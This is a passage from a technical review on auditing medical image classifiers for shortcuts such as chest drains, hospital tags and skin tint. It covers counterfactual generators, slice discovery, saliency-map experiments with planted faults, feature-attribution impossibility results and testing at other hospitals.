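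All of these findings are hypotheses. If moving the eyeliner setting raises the output, something in the altered pixels affects the classifier, but one setting can change several features of the image at once. *TACE* (2024), which proposes a competing method, criticises StylEx for often altering the shape of the organ itself. An effect on the classifier also doesn't explain why an attribute and a condition occur together in patients. Lang and colleagues say they did not design the method to assess causality.

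The researchers retrained their classifiers from published research and did not test a product. A manufacturer could use StylEx on a finished classifier, because the method leaves the classifier unchanged. The manufacturer would need a large image collection and, at the scale of this work, eight days on four of Google's TPU chips to train each generator. StylEx works best on standardised images and can work less well on ordinary photographs of skin, where backgrounds, angles and lighting vary.

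### Searching for the patients a classifier fails on

An auditor without a generator can start from the classifier's mistakes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a reproduction of a well-known chest X-ray classifier. A radiologist reviewed its pneumothorax errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and scored the classifier on each group separately.

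Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with new classifiers trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. The AUCs were:

| Training images | Test images | Mixed cases | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

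In the original test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall figure of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. It obscured much weaker performance on untreated patients, whose lives may be at risk.

The gap doesn't prove that the classifier detects drains, because doctors may leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. The classifier in that study gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even among patients labelled as having no pneumothorax, where the size of the collapse can't explain the difference.

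They found the drains through an automated search called slice discovery. Software takes the numbers from the classifier's last internal layer, compresses them to 128 per image, and groups similar images separately for patients with and without the disease. It then ranks the groups by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0). A person compares the best and worst groups and tries to identify what distinguishes them.

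This search also helped to explain why earlier researchers had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Among people without pneumothorax in CheXpert, 23% of men and 15% of women had a drain. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains in the test set, the difference in AUC between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. So a shortcut that is not itself based on sex can still produce unequal results for men and women.

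For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the search suggested that the classifier used heart monitor cables as a shortcut, which the team believed to be a new finding. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the sampled images in the worst group and 10% in the best group. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% in the worst group and 99% in the best. A classifier that treats cables as a sign of disease would be expected to produce this pattern. However, the labellers weren't radiologists, and nobody added or removed cables to test the idea directly.

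When a classifier does poorly on a group of images, a shortcut isn't always the cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones, and the simplest explanation is that subtle fractures are hard to see. They found this group by choosing the fracture types in advance and labelling them all, which works only for groups that somebody thinks of. Reading through errors depends on what the reader notices and can miss rare groups. Clustering depends less on the reader, but it has to separate the right images. In their test, it separated images with drains well but found nothing useful in X-rays of limbs.

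Newer versions of the search aim to improve the features that the software clusters. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that a classifier's internal features can hide failures because training makes the network discard variation such as image noise. They instead grouped X-rays by how much coarse and fine detail each contains. AUCs differed more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and disease mix, in some cases nearly twice as much.

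Their argument against internal features is only half right, because a classifier computes its output from those features and every failure must pass through them. But the features of a blurred image of a diseased lung might resemble those of a healthy lung, with nothing to mark the image as part of a distinct group. The drawback of their own method is that most people can't see an "unusual balance of fine detail", so a developer would still have to work out whether a scanner, a software setting or something else caused it.

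Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, make groups of errors easier to name. Their software also uses radiology reports and image records, and lists words unusually common among the errors, such as "tube" and "line". They have tested it only on faults they created themselves.

Researchers can also look for possible sources of bias before a classifier exists. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) introduces G-AUDIT, which rates each recorded attribute of a dataset on how useful it is for predicting the label and how easily a model can detect it. Attributes that rate high on both are the first to check in a later audit. They often describe how a hospital recorded the data rather than anything about the patient.

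The hip-fracture audit used X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, and most of the other audits used public datasets. None of them tested a classifier that was on the market.

### Sorting saliency maps into clusters

Someone who looks at saliency maps one by one can easily miss a shortcut that affects a small share of images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a way to examine a whole dataset. Software computes a saliency map for every image in a class, links each map to those most similar to it, and looks for clusters. If the classifier recognises every horse in roughly the same way, for example, the maps should form one cluster. A separate cluster suggests a different strategy, and a person inspects some of its images.

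A classifier that gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue is called a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. In the best-known case, as *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts, about a fifth of the horse pictures in a public photograph collection had a watermark in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that a classifier had learned to recognise the watermark and failed once they removed it.

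A cluster can also have a more ordinary cause, such as near-duplicate images in the dataset. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranked the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, by how cleanly their maps split into clusters. The laptop class stood out because it contained many near-copies of one image.

These demonstrations used everyday photographs and handwritten digits, not medical images. In medicine, the method should work best for marks in a fixed position, such as a letter in the corner of an X-ray. Like a single saliency map, it is unlikely to reveal a pink tint.

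### Newer ways of altering and generating images

StylEx searches for anything that changes a classifier's output, whereas *RoentMod* tests the effect of a chosen change. It adds a disease to a normal chest X-ray according to a written instruction, to test whether a classifier's scores for *other* diseases change. In all four public research models tested, including two foundation models (large models trained for many tasks), adding one disease changed the scores for the rest. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised every other score it gave by between 20 and 58 percentile points.

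The editor itself causes some of this. Radiologists who reviewed its output saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to add only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each other disease. A higher score for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct, but a higher score for a hernia after fluid is added is more suspicious. The radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but they saw no real images for comparison.

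*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a related edit that makes an X-ray appear to have been taken from a different view. Its shortcut audit used classifiers that the researchers had deliberately biased.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that generators have a more basic problem. A generator is one opaque network used to explain another, so an auditor can't easily tell which of the two is responsible for a change. Their software avoids the second network. For each image that the classifier labels diseased, it covers up parts of the image until it finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label. Given an image labelled healthy, it finds the most similar diseased image. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy image, step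 by step, towards the values in the diseased image's minimal set until the label changes. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues ran the test on two existing research classifiers without retraining them. The best version changed the classifier's prediction for 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin images while keeping changes to each image within tight limits. Two generator-based methods usually needed much larger changes. Kelly and colleagues do not yet know whether clinicians find the altered images useful.

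They also don't require the altered image to look like real disease, since any small change that flips the classifier's output reveals something about it. But a developer trying to predict failures at another hospital needs changes that could occur there, and an artificial patch may show only that the classifier is fragile. The method is also badly suited to attributes such as tint or exposure, because its edits are local.

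Another way to address doubts about generators is to test the altered images on other classifiers. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* altered images of colorectal tumour tissue from a public research collection to change the predicted probability of a genetic feature. The predictions of three independent classifiers shifted in the same direction, which suggests that the changes weren't just noise tailored to one network. This test is less helpful for finding faults, because other classifiers may not share a fault, and if they all learned the same shortcut they will agree anyway.

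In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) generated an entire test set instead of altering real images. Public collections contain few melanomas on dark skin, so the team generated 850 melanoma images for every combination of two sexes, eight age groups and six skin types, 81,600 images in all. They measured the share of melanomas each of three public research classifiers detected in each group and compared the results with those on real images.

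The paper concludes that real and artificial images show similar trends. This holds for sex, since in both sets the same two classifiers did better on men and the same one did better on women. The figures for skin type don't support much confidence in that conclusion. The classifier MelaNet did best on the lightest real skin (69% detected) and worst on the second-darkest (35%), but among the artificial images it did best on the darkest skin type (70%). This may be partly because the generated skin doesn't become steadily darker across the six types. Detection rates could also differ widely between real and artificial images. Among men, DeepGuide found 24% of the real melanomas and 6% of the artificial ones. A developer who relied on the artificial images could have missed a serious weakness on dark skin, which is the problem such a test set is meant to reveal.

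### Faults found and faults missed

A case audit can show that a classifier depends on something it shouldn't. The evidence is strongest when researchers confirm the dependence with separate evidence, such as the tint experiment on the skin-lesion classifiers or the high scores for patients who had drains but no pneumothorax. Most of the evidence concerns research models. Of the classifiers discussed so far, the phone apps in the skin-lesion audit are the closest to products that patients might use. Manufacturers may audit their own classifiers without publishing the results.

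No case audit can show how many dependences it missed, because nobody has a complete list for a real classifier. For example, nobody suggested that heart-monitor cables might be a shortcut until 2024, although researchers had been studying the NIH and CheXpert X-rays for years and had known about the drains since 2019. So an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a classifier is sound, and one that finds ten attributes may have found most of the important ones or only a few. Researchers can count the misses only when they have built the shortcuts into the classifier themselves.

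## Experiments with faults built in on purpose

In a planted-fault experiment, researchers train some classifiers with a built-in fault and some sound ones for comparison. For example, they might stamp a hospital's initials on every training X-ray that shows a particular disease. They can then score the audit like a diagnostic test. In an invented example, auditors examine 20 faulty classifiers and 20 sound ones, and report a fault in 15 of the faulty ones and 8 of the sound ones. They miss 25% of the faults and raise false alarms about 40% of the sound classifiers. Both figures matter, because an auditor who called every classifier faulty would miss no faults but would raise a false alarm about every sound classifier.

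Planted faults are usually simpler and stronger than natural ones. A method that finds a hospital's initials in an image may still miss a slight tint, so these experiments can overstate how well a method works in practice.

The results also depend on what the auditor knows beforehand. A fault is known if someone already suspects it and only has to check whether the classifier has it, and unknown if the auditor has to work out what, if anything, is wrong. Reliance on chest drains was an unknown fault until a radiologist noticed the pattern, and after that any developer could test for it. A developer needs to find both kinds of fault before multi-site validation, but most experiments have tested only known ones.

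### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted each fault, which was a small tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background, in the images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag only to images of children in the pre-puberty group.

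The researchers then checked that the classifier had learned the fault. They took images without the tag that the classifier did not label as pre-puberty, added the tag, and measured the share it now labelled as pre-puberty, called the spurious score. A classifier counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. These faults are extreme, since the tag overrides the rest of the image more than 85% of the time, and few natural shortcuts are likely to be that strong.

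The team tested four kinds of saliency map, all based on the gradient. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three main comparisons:

- For a known fault, they compared the faulty classifier's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
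- For an unknown fault, they compared the faulty classifier's map of an *untagged* image with a sound classifier's map of the same image. An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may only look at ordinary images. A high score is bad, because the faulty classifier then looks normal.
- For false alarms, they compared a sound classifier's map of a tagged image with the ideal map for a faulty classifier. A high score is bad, because the map marks a tag that the classifier ignores.

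The scores for the tag in hand X-rays were:

| Saliency method | Known fault (high is good) | Unknown fault (high is bad) | False alarm (high is bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the classifier relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the classifier didn't. Guided Backpropagation had the best score for the known fault and the worst for false alarms. With dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of sound classifiers matched the ideal map for a faulty classifier slightly better (0.76) than faulty classifiers' own maps did (0.71). A developer who saw the tag marked on one of those maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the classifier used it.

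None of the methods worked well on the blurred background, which has no sharp edge for a map to highlight. Even for the known fault, their scores on hand X-rays were only 0.13 to 0.21.

The scores for the unknown fault are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their definition a high score is the bad result, and three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so their maps of ordinary images did differ between faulty and sound classifiers. An auditor might still miss the fault, because the difference may not look like a fault to anyone. Maps from two sound classifiers might also differ just as much, which none of the three comparisons measures. A developer also has no sound version of the classifier for comparison. The scores are therefore little evidence for or against the maps' ability to reveal unknown faults, and the experiment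 with people is better evidence.

The team also tested TCAV, the concept-score method. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team supplied them as concepts, but had difficulty with the blur. When the team supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test couldn't tell the faulty classifiers' scores from the sound ones'. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. A variant called ACE finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, which could in principle help with unknown faults. But its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images the team tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

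The last method ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the auditor chose a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images also had tags if the classifier was faulty. An auditor who didn't suspect the tag would have no reason to choose such an image. The share of top-ranked images from the correct class, a common measure of the quality of these rankings, was even higher when the classifier was faulty.

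### What 200 people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. They assigned participants at random to two groups and told only one group about possible faults. Participants saw a classifier's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

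| Explanation | Not told, sound classifier | Not told, faulty classifier | Told, sound classifier | Told, faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper's summary is that no method was effective for people who hadn't been told about the faults, but the medians are a little more favourable. Without explanations, these participants gave both the faulty and the sound classifier a median of 4. With any of the three explanations, the faulty classifier's median was 3, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. The sound classifier's median was still 4 with saliency maps or TCAV, so participants weren't just becoming suspicious of everything. With influential training images it was also 3, which does look like general suspicion.

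Explanations made participants less enthusiastic about a classifier they should have rejected, but 3 is still the middle of the scale, so many would presumably have accepted it. The only median below 3 came from participants who knew about the possible faults and had TCAV scores. Knowing about the faults wasn't enough on its own, since participants who knew about them but had no explanation gave the faulty classifier a 4 and the sound one a 3.

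The study is weak evidence about how well a professional audit of a medical classifier would work. The task involved dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 of the 200 had no familiarity with machine learning. They gave an overall rating and a reason for it, whereas the dermatologists in the skin-lesion audit listed specific differences between images. A dedicated team would probably find more faults. But many developers only glance at a few heatmaps before deciding that a classifier seems fine, and the study gives reason to doubt that practice.

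*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported a similar outcome. The planted fault was a link between animal and background, with every bird shown against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The saliency maps closely matched the expected background pattern, with scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but participants did not convincingly reject the faulty classifier. They did reject classifiers with other kinds of bug.

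### Objections to the measures

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity scores have no clear zero point. They compared an imaginary ideal heatmap method, which always marks the right thing, with one that produces random noise. On the measure for known faults, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. Someone who saw only the 0.965 would think the noise worked very well. The scores also have different units for heatmaps, concepts and training images, so they can't show which kind of explanation is best.

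Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a second network, the detector, to tell from an explanation whether the classifier behind it was faulty. For each planted fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound classifiers. They then trained the detector on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the detector's accuracy on this test, and 50% means the explanations contain no information the detector could use. The ideal heatmaps now scored 82% and the noise 51%.

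The test used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the artefact. With real heatmaps, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second collection, it was almost as accurate with heatmaps for images that lacked the artefact and came from classes unrelated to it. People looking at those heatmaps would see no obvious sign of a fault.

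The criticism of the measures is sound, and it is a reason for caution about the similarity scores in the table above. The positive result is less useful than it seems, because the detector had learned from 70 classifiers with exactly the fault it was looking for. A developer who doesn't suspect the fault can't produce those examples. According to the title, some explanations "may be effective" for unknown faults, but this fault was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it in words. The experiment does show that the explanations contained information that people would probably have overlooked, so better software might extract more from them. Nobody knows yet whether the same is true of X-rays, which vary far more than drawings of shapes.

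### A chest X-ray test with better results

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) got more encouraging results with classifiers trained to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert. The planted faults were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted obstruction across the bottom of the image, all modelled on artefacts that occur in real X-rays. The team added a fault to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with an enlarged heart, and never to the others. The test images contained the fault in the same proportion, so the AUC rose as the fault became more common and came close to 1 when every diseased image had it. The worst classifier would therefore have scored highest on an internal test.

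They scored each explanation by the share of the fault's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels it marked most strongly. They used only images for which adding the fault changed the prediction, so the classifier was certainly using it. They also checked whether the explanation changed when the fault was added or removed, as it should if the classifier depends on the fault.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best of the six methods. SHAP covers up different combinations of image regions and estimates how much each region contributes to the output on average. It was excellent at finding the tag but poor at finding the bright lines, probably because it covers up blocks, which suit a small, compact object. Attri-Net, a classifier that explains itself, uses a counterfactual generator to produce a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on those maps. It was the only method that marked the bright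 lines in a way people could easily interpret. The gradient-based methods did badly. Guided Backpropagation marked the location of the fault about equally strongly whether or not the classifier had learned it, which agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' results on false alarms.

Sun and colleagues' results show that the choice of explanation method matters a lot for known faults. Their conclusion that SHAP and Attri-Net can "reliably identify faulty model behavior" is too strong, because the scoring software knew where the fault was and no person had to notice it from a map. The researchers themselves call experiments with people the ultimate test. The results don't contradict Adebayo and colleagues' findings on unknown faults. Developers can't use Attri-Net to audit an existing classifier, because they have to build the classifier that way from the start.

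A later experiment in *Attri-Net* (2024) is closer to the situation of an auditor who suspects nothing. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to images of enlarged hearts. Attri-Net can summarise the features it uses to identify each disease in a single picture, and the text was so legible in the picture for enlarged heart that anyone who looked would probably have noticed it. Fainter traces also appeared in the picture for oedema (excess fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had not added the text for that disease. This is probably because the two conditions often occur together. A developer who checked only the picture for enlarged heart would have missed the fault's effect on oedema.

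### Planted faults and counterfactual images

Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactual images, the kind of explanation used in the skin-lesion audit. Sun and colleagues included one method that generates them, Gifsplanation, but it is not one of the two methods they recommend.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (September 2026) reports the most informative test so far. The researchers planted a fault by selecting training images so that the direction of the X-ray predicted pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Staff usually take X-rays from back to front if the patient can stand, and from front to back if the patient is in bed. At the weakest of ten levels of this link, 18% of the back-to-front images and 10% of the front-to-back images showed an effusion. At the strongest level, 81% and 0.6% did.

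For every test image, the generator made a version that looked as if the X-ray had been taken from the opposite direction, and the team counted how often the classifier changed its answer about effusion. The answer changed for 11% of images when the built-in fault was weakest and 47% when it was strongest. Ordinary alterations, such as flipping the image or shifting it slightly, produced no such trend, so the increase wasn't due to general fragility. The AUC also declined, but it stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not indicate that the direction of the X-ray was the problem.

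This is good evidence that counterfactual images can expose a known fault and give a rough idea of its strength. A single result is harder for a developer to interpret, because the paper sets no cut-off between a sound classifier and a faulty one, and 11% of answers changed even at the weakest level. The generator may have caused some of those changes. When it altered the direction, separate classifiers agreed with the original effusion label only 73% of the time. Those classifiers also make mistakes, but the generator may sometimes have added or removed fluid, in which case a changed answer would be correct. The rates also varied between experiments. In the paper's work on repairs, untreated classifiers changed 7% of their answers at the weakest level and 59% at the strongest.

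The researchers knew which attribute to alter, so the experiment can't show whether counterfactual images reveal faults that nobody suspects. Counterfactuals might miss some faults because a generator stops once it has changed the classifier's output. If darkening a mole is enough, the generator doesn't need to change the hair or the tint, even if the classifier also uses those. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore recommends making several different counterfactuals of each image, ideally with one change in each, so that together they cover everything the classifier relies on. The skin-lesion audit made one benign and one malignant version per image, so it may have missed attributes that the generator didn't need to change. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025)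 points out that saliency maps can miss a classifier's sensitivity to geometric changes, which don't correspond to any particular group of pixels.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches for unknown faults in classifiers outside medicine. The software, built around a large language model, receives a classifier and a target, such as "vase", but no list of attributes to test. It proposes an attribute that might affect the scores, generates or edits images to test the idea, and records the classifier's scores. It then checks its conclusion on new images with and without the attribute. If the scores for the two sets don't differ as predicted, it starts again, for up to ten rounds. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

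Li and colleagues tested this on 130 image-recognition models with planted dependences of 18 types, including colour, background and the sex of the person in the picture. The repeated checking clearly improved the results. The software also found unplanted dependences in widely used models. One model recognised teachers by their classrooms, and another used pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians.

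This is close to a blinded test, since the software was not given the fault in advance. But all 130 models had a planted dependence, so the benchmark can measure how often the software misses a fault, but not how often it would report one in a sound model. The models also hadn't learned their faults from data. The researchers created each fault by combining an object detector with a separate attribute detector and lowering the score if the attribute was absent. A fault that a network has learned is likely to be messier. Applying this approach to medicine would also require software that can edit X-rays or skin photographs without introducing unintended changes, which has been a problem for several medical image generators.

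No published experiment seems to have given auditors counterfactual images from both faulty and sound medical classifiers without telling them what to look for. Until someone runs such a blinded trial, we won't know how often an audit like the one of the skin-lesion classifiers misses real faults or reports faults that aren't there.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Experiments can only test particular methods on particular classifiers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit for methods that give each feature of an input a number for its contribution to the output. In an image, the features can be single pixels. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

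- Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as an all-black image.
- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, the contribution of each feature depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often cite them as reasons to trust these methods.

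Completeness can mislead because the contributions reflect a comparison with the baseline, not how the output responds to small changes in the actual image. Suppose a model's output depends only on the brightness of a tag, and the baseline is black. If the output rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the tag goes from black to medium grey and then stays at 0.8, a light grey tag gets a contribution of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although making it slightly lighter or darker has no effect. If the output instead rises from 0.2 and then falls, passing back through 0.2 when the tag is light grey, the contribution is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, although a small change in brightness would alter the output.

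Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any reasonably flexible type of model, including neural networks. For any behaviour near the image and any contribution you like, some model has both. So a model that ignores a feature near this image and one that responds to it can receive the same number, and no rule based on that number can distinguish them. In the terms used for diagnostic tests, any such rule satisfies

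sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where both are worst-case values over all the models in question. Flipping a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1.

The theorem means that a SHAP value of zero doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a watermark, and a large value doesn't prove that changing the watermark slightly would matter. It doesn't prove that SHAP fails on most real classifiers, since SHAP may work better on trained networks than in the worst case. It also covers only changes within a limited range around the image, with the baseline outside that range. Sun and colleagues instead tested the effect of adding or removing a whole tag, so their good results with SHAP don't conflict with the theorem.

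Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in practice. On three collections of small everyday images, they checked whether each method could identify individual pixels that affected the output. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and simpler methods, including the plain gradient, all performed close to random guessing. On tabular data, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. Single pixels are a harsh test, because developers don't care about any one pixel, but the results show that the problem described by the theorem does occur in practice.

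The theorem doesn't apply to directly changing a feature and recording the output, as the skin-lesion team did with tint. For this approach Bilodeau and colleagues prove a positive result. Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. If the developer tries n random changes, there are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

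1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in output, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five tries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. A ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 tries, which is still feasible for a computer. But the developer has to specify which pixels to change, so the guarantee applies only to faults that somebody already suspects.

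## What tests at other hospitals catch and miss

A developer can test a classifier at another hospital without suspecting any particular fault. If performance drops there, the developer learns that something is wrong, though not necessarily what. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the classifier may recognise the disease or may use a shortcut that also works at the second hospital.

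### A classifier that reads only a marker

Suppose that radiographers at one hospital tend to put a small marker on X-rays of patients who look seriously ill. The marker is on 90% of the images with the disease and 10% of those without it. A classifier trained there learns to call every marked image diseased and ignores everything else. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients at each of three hospitals, the results are:

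| Hospital | Diseased patients with marker | Healthy patients with marker | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, source of the training images | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| B, same habit as A | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| C, marker unrelated to disease | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

If the marker is on a share *a* of diseased patients and a share *b* of healthy ones, the classifier's sensitivity is *a* and its specificity is 1 − *b*, so

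sensitivity + specificity − 1 = *a* − *b*.

This score depends entirely on how the radiographers use markers. It is 0.8 at hospitals A and B and 0 at hospital C, the same as for a coin flip. If the staff at C never used markers, sensitivity would be 0% and specificity 100%, which also gives a score of 0.

Pooling the results from the three hospitals would partly hide the problem. Sensitivity and specificity would both be 77%, and a developer might blame the drop from 90% on harder cases. The separate results for each hospital show that the classifier doesn't work at all at hospital C.

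Testing at more hospitals helps if some of them use the marker differently from A. If 80% of hospitals use it as A does and the developer picks *k* of them at random, the chance that none exposes the fault is 0.8ᵏ, which is 80% for one hospital, 41% for four and 11% for ten. Hospitals in one region, or with the same equipment supplier, probably resemble each other more than a random sample would, so the real chance of missing the fault is likely higher.

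Testing at more hospitals will not expose a classifier's reliance on a medical practice that every hospital follows. Chest drains are close to being such a case, because they are a standard treatment for pneumothorax, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that classifiers exploiting common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use. To find this kind of fault, the developer has to compare the classifier's results for patients with and without a drain, and data from one hospital may be enough.

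### How a site test is run, and what it takes

The developer first finalizes the classifier and its decision threshold, then obtains images and diagnoses from the outside hospital. The classifier scores the images, and the developer calculates the same measures as in the internal test, with confidence intervals. If the test includes several hospitals, the developer reports results for each hospital and for all of them combined.

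Much of the work of testing a classifier at other hospitals is making the data comparable. Zech and colleagues needed only frontal chest X-rays, but the view labels from Mount Sinai and Indiana were unreliable, so they labelled 892 X-rays by hand and trained networks to remove the side views. The diagnoses were also extracted in three different ways. Curators had read the Indiana reports, one software system had processed the NIH reports, and the team built another for Mount Sinai after labelling 405 reports by hand. The Mount Sinai system counted a disease as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. A classifier can therefore seem to get worse at a new hospital because pneumonia is labelled by a slightly different standard there.

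Zech and colleagues reset the threshold for each test set to achieve about 95% sensitivity. This is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but it requires labelled cases from the new hospital. In ordinary use, a hospital would probably receive the product with a threshold already set. The predicted probabilities transferred badly in this study, with calibration slopes ranging from 0.047 to 10.4. The ideal slope is 1, which means that the observed risk rises in step with the predicted probability.

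The number of diseased patients largely determines how precise the test is. For a sensitivity *s* measured on *n* diseased patients, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

If sensitivity is 90%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 39 diseased patients and 6 points with 100. Indiana's 3,807 X-rays included 39 pneumonia cases, so finding 100 would have required nearly 10,000 X-rays. A developer can instead add extra diseased patients to the test, but the share of flagged patients who have the disease will then be higher than it would be in practice.

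Each new hospital usually means another ethics review and another data contract, unless the images are already public. Some developers send their software to the hospital so that the images never leave, but someone there still has to run the software and supply the diagnoses. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) list the logistics of multi-centre trials among the barriers to better evidence. They also argue that investors reward companies for reaching the market quickly, while trials bring little immediate return. They leave cost modelling to future research, and their argument is about prospective trials, which generally require much more than a test on stored images.

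### Pneumonia: the choice of hospital changes the answer

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues is best known for the classifier they trained on two hospital systems together. They also trained classifiers on each system alone, and the results show how much a single external test depends on which hospital it uses.

| Training hospital | AUC at the same hospital | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC at Indiana |
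|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |

Each classifier did significantly worse at the other's training hospital, but neither drop at Indiana was statistically significant. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the test could easily miss a real drop, so a developer who had tested only there might have concluded without enough evidence that either classifier transferred well. For the NIH classifier, the 95% confidence interval at Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with a serious decline or a modest improvement.

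In the resampling experiment, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of the same size and with the same overall share of pneumonia, but divided the cases differently between Mount Sinai and NIH. With pneumonia in 5% of patients at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 internally and 0.641 at Indiana. A developer who chose the classifier with the highest internal AUC would therefore have chosen this second one, which performed worst of the five at Indiana.

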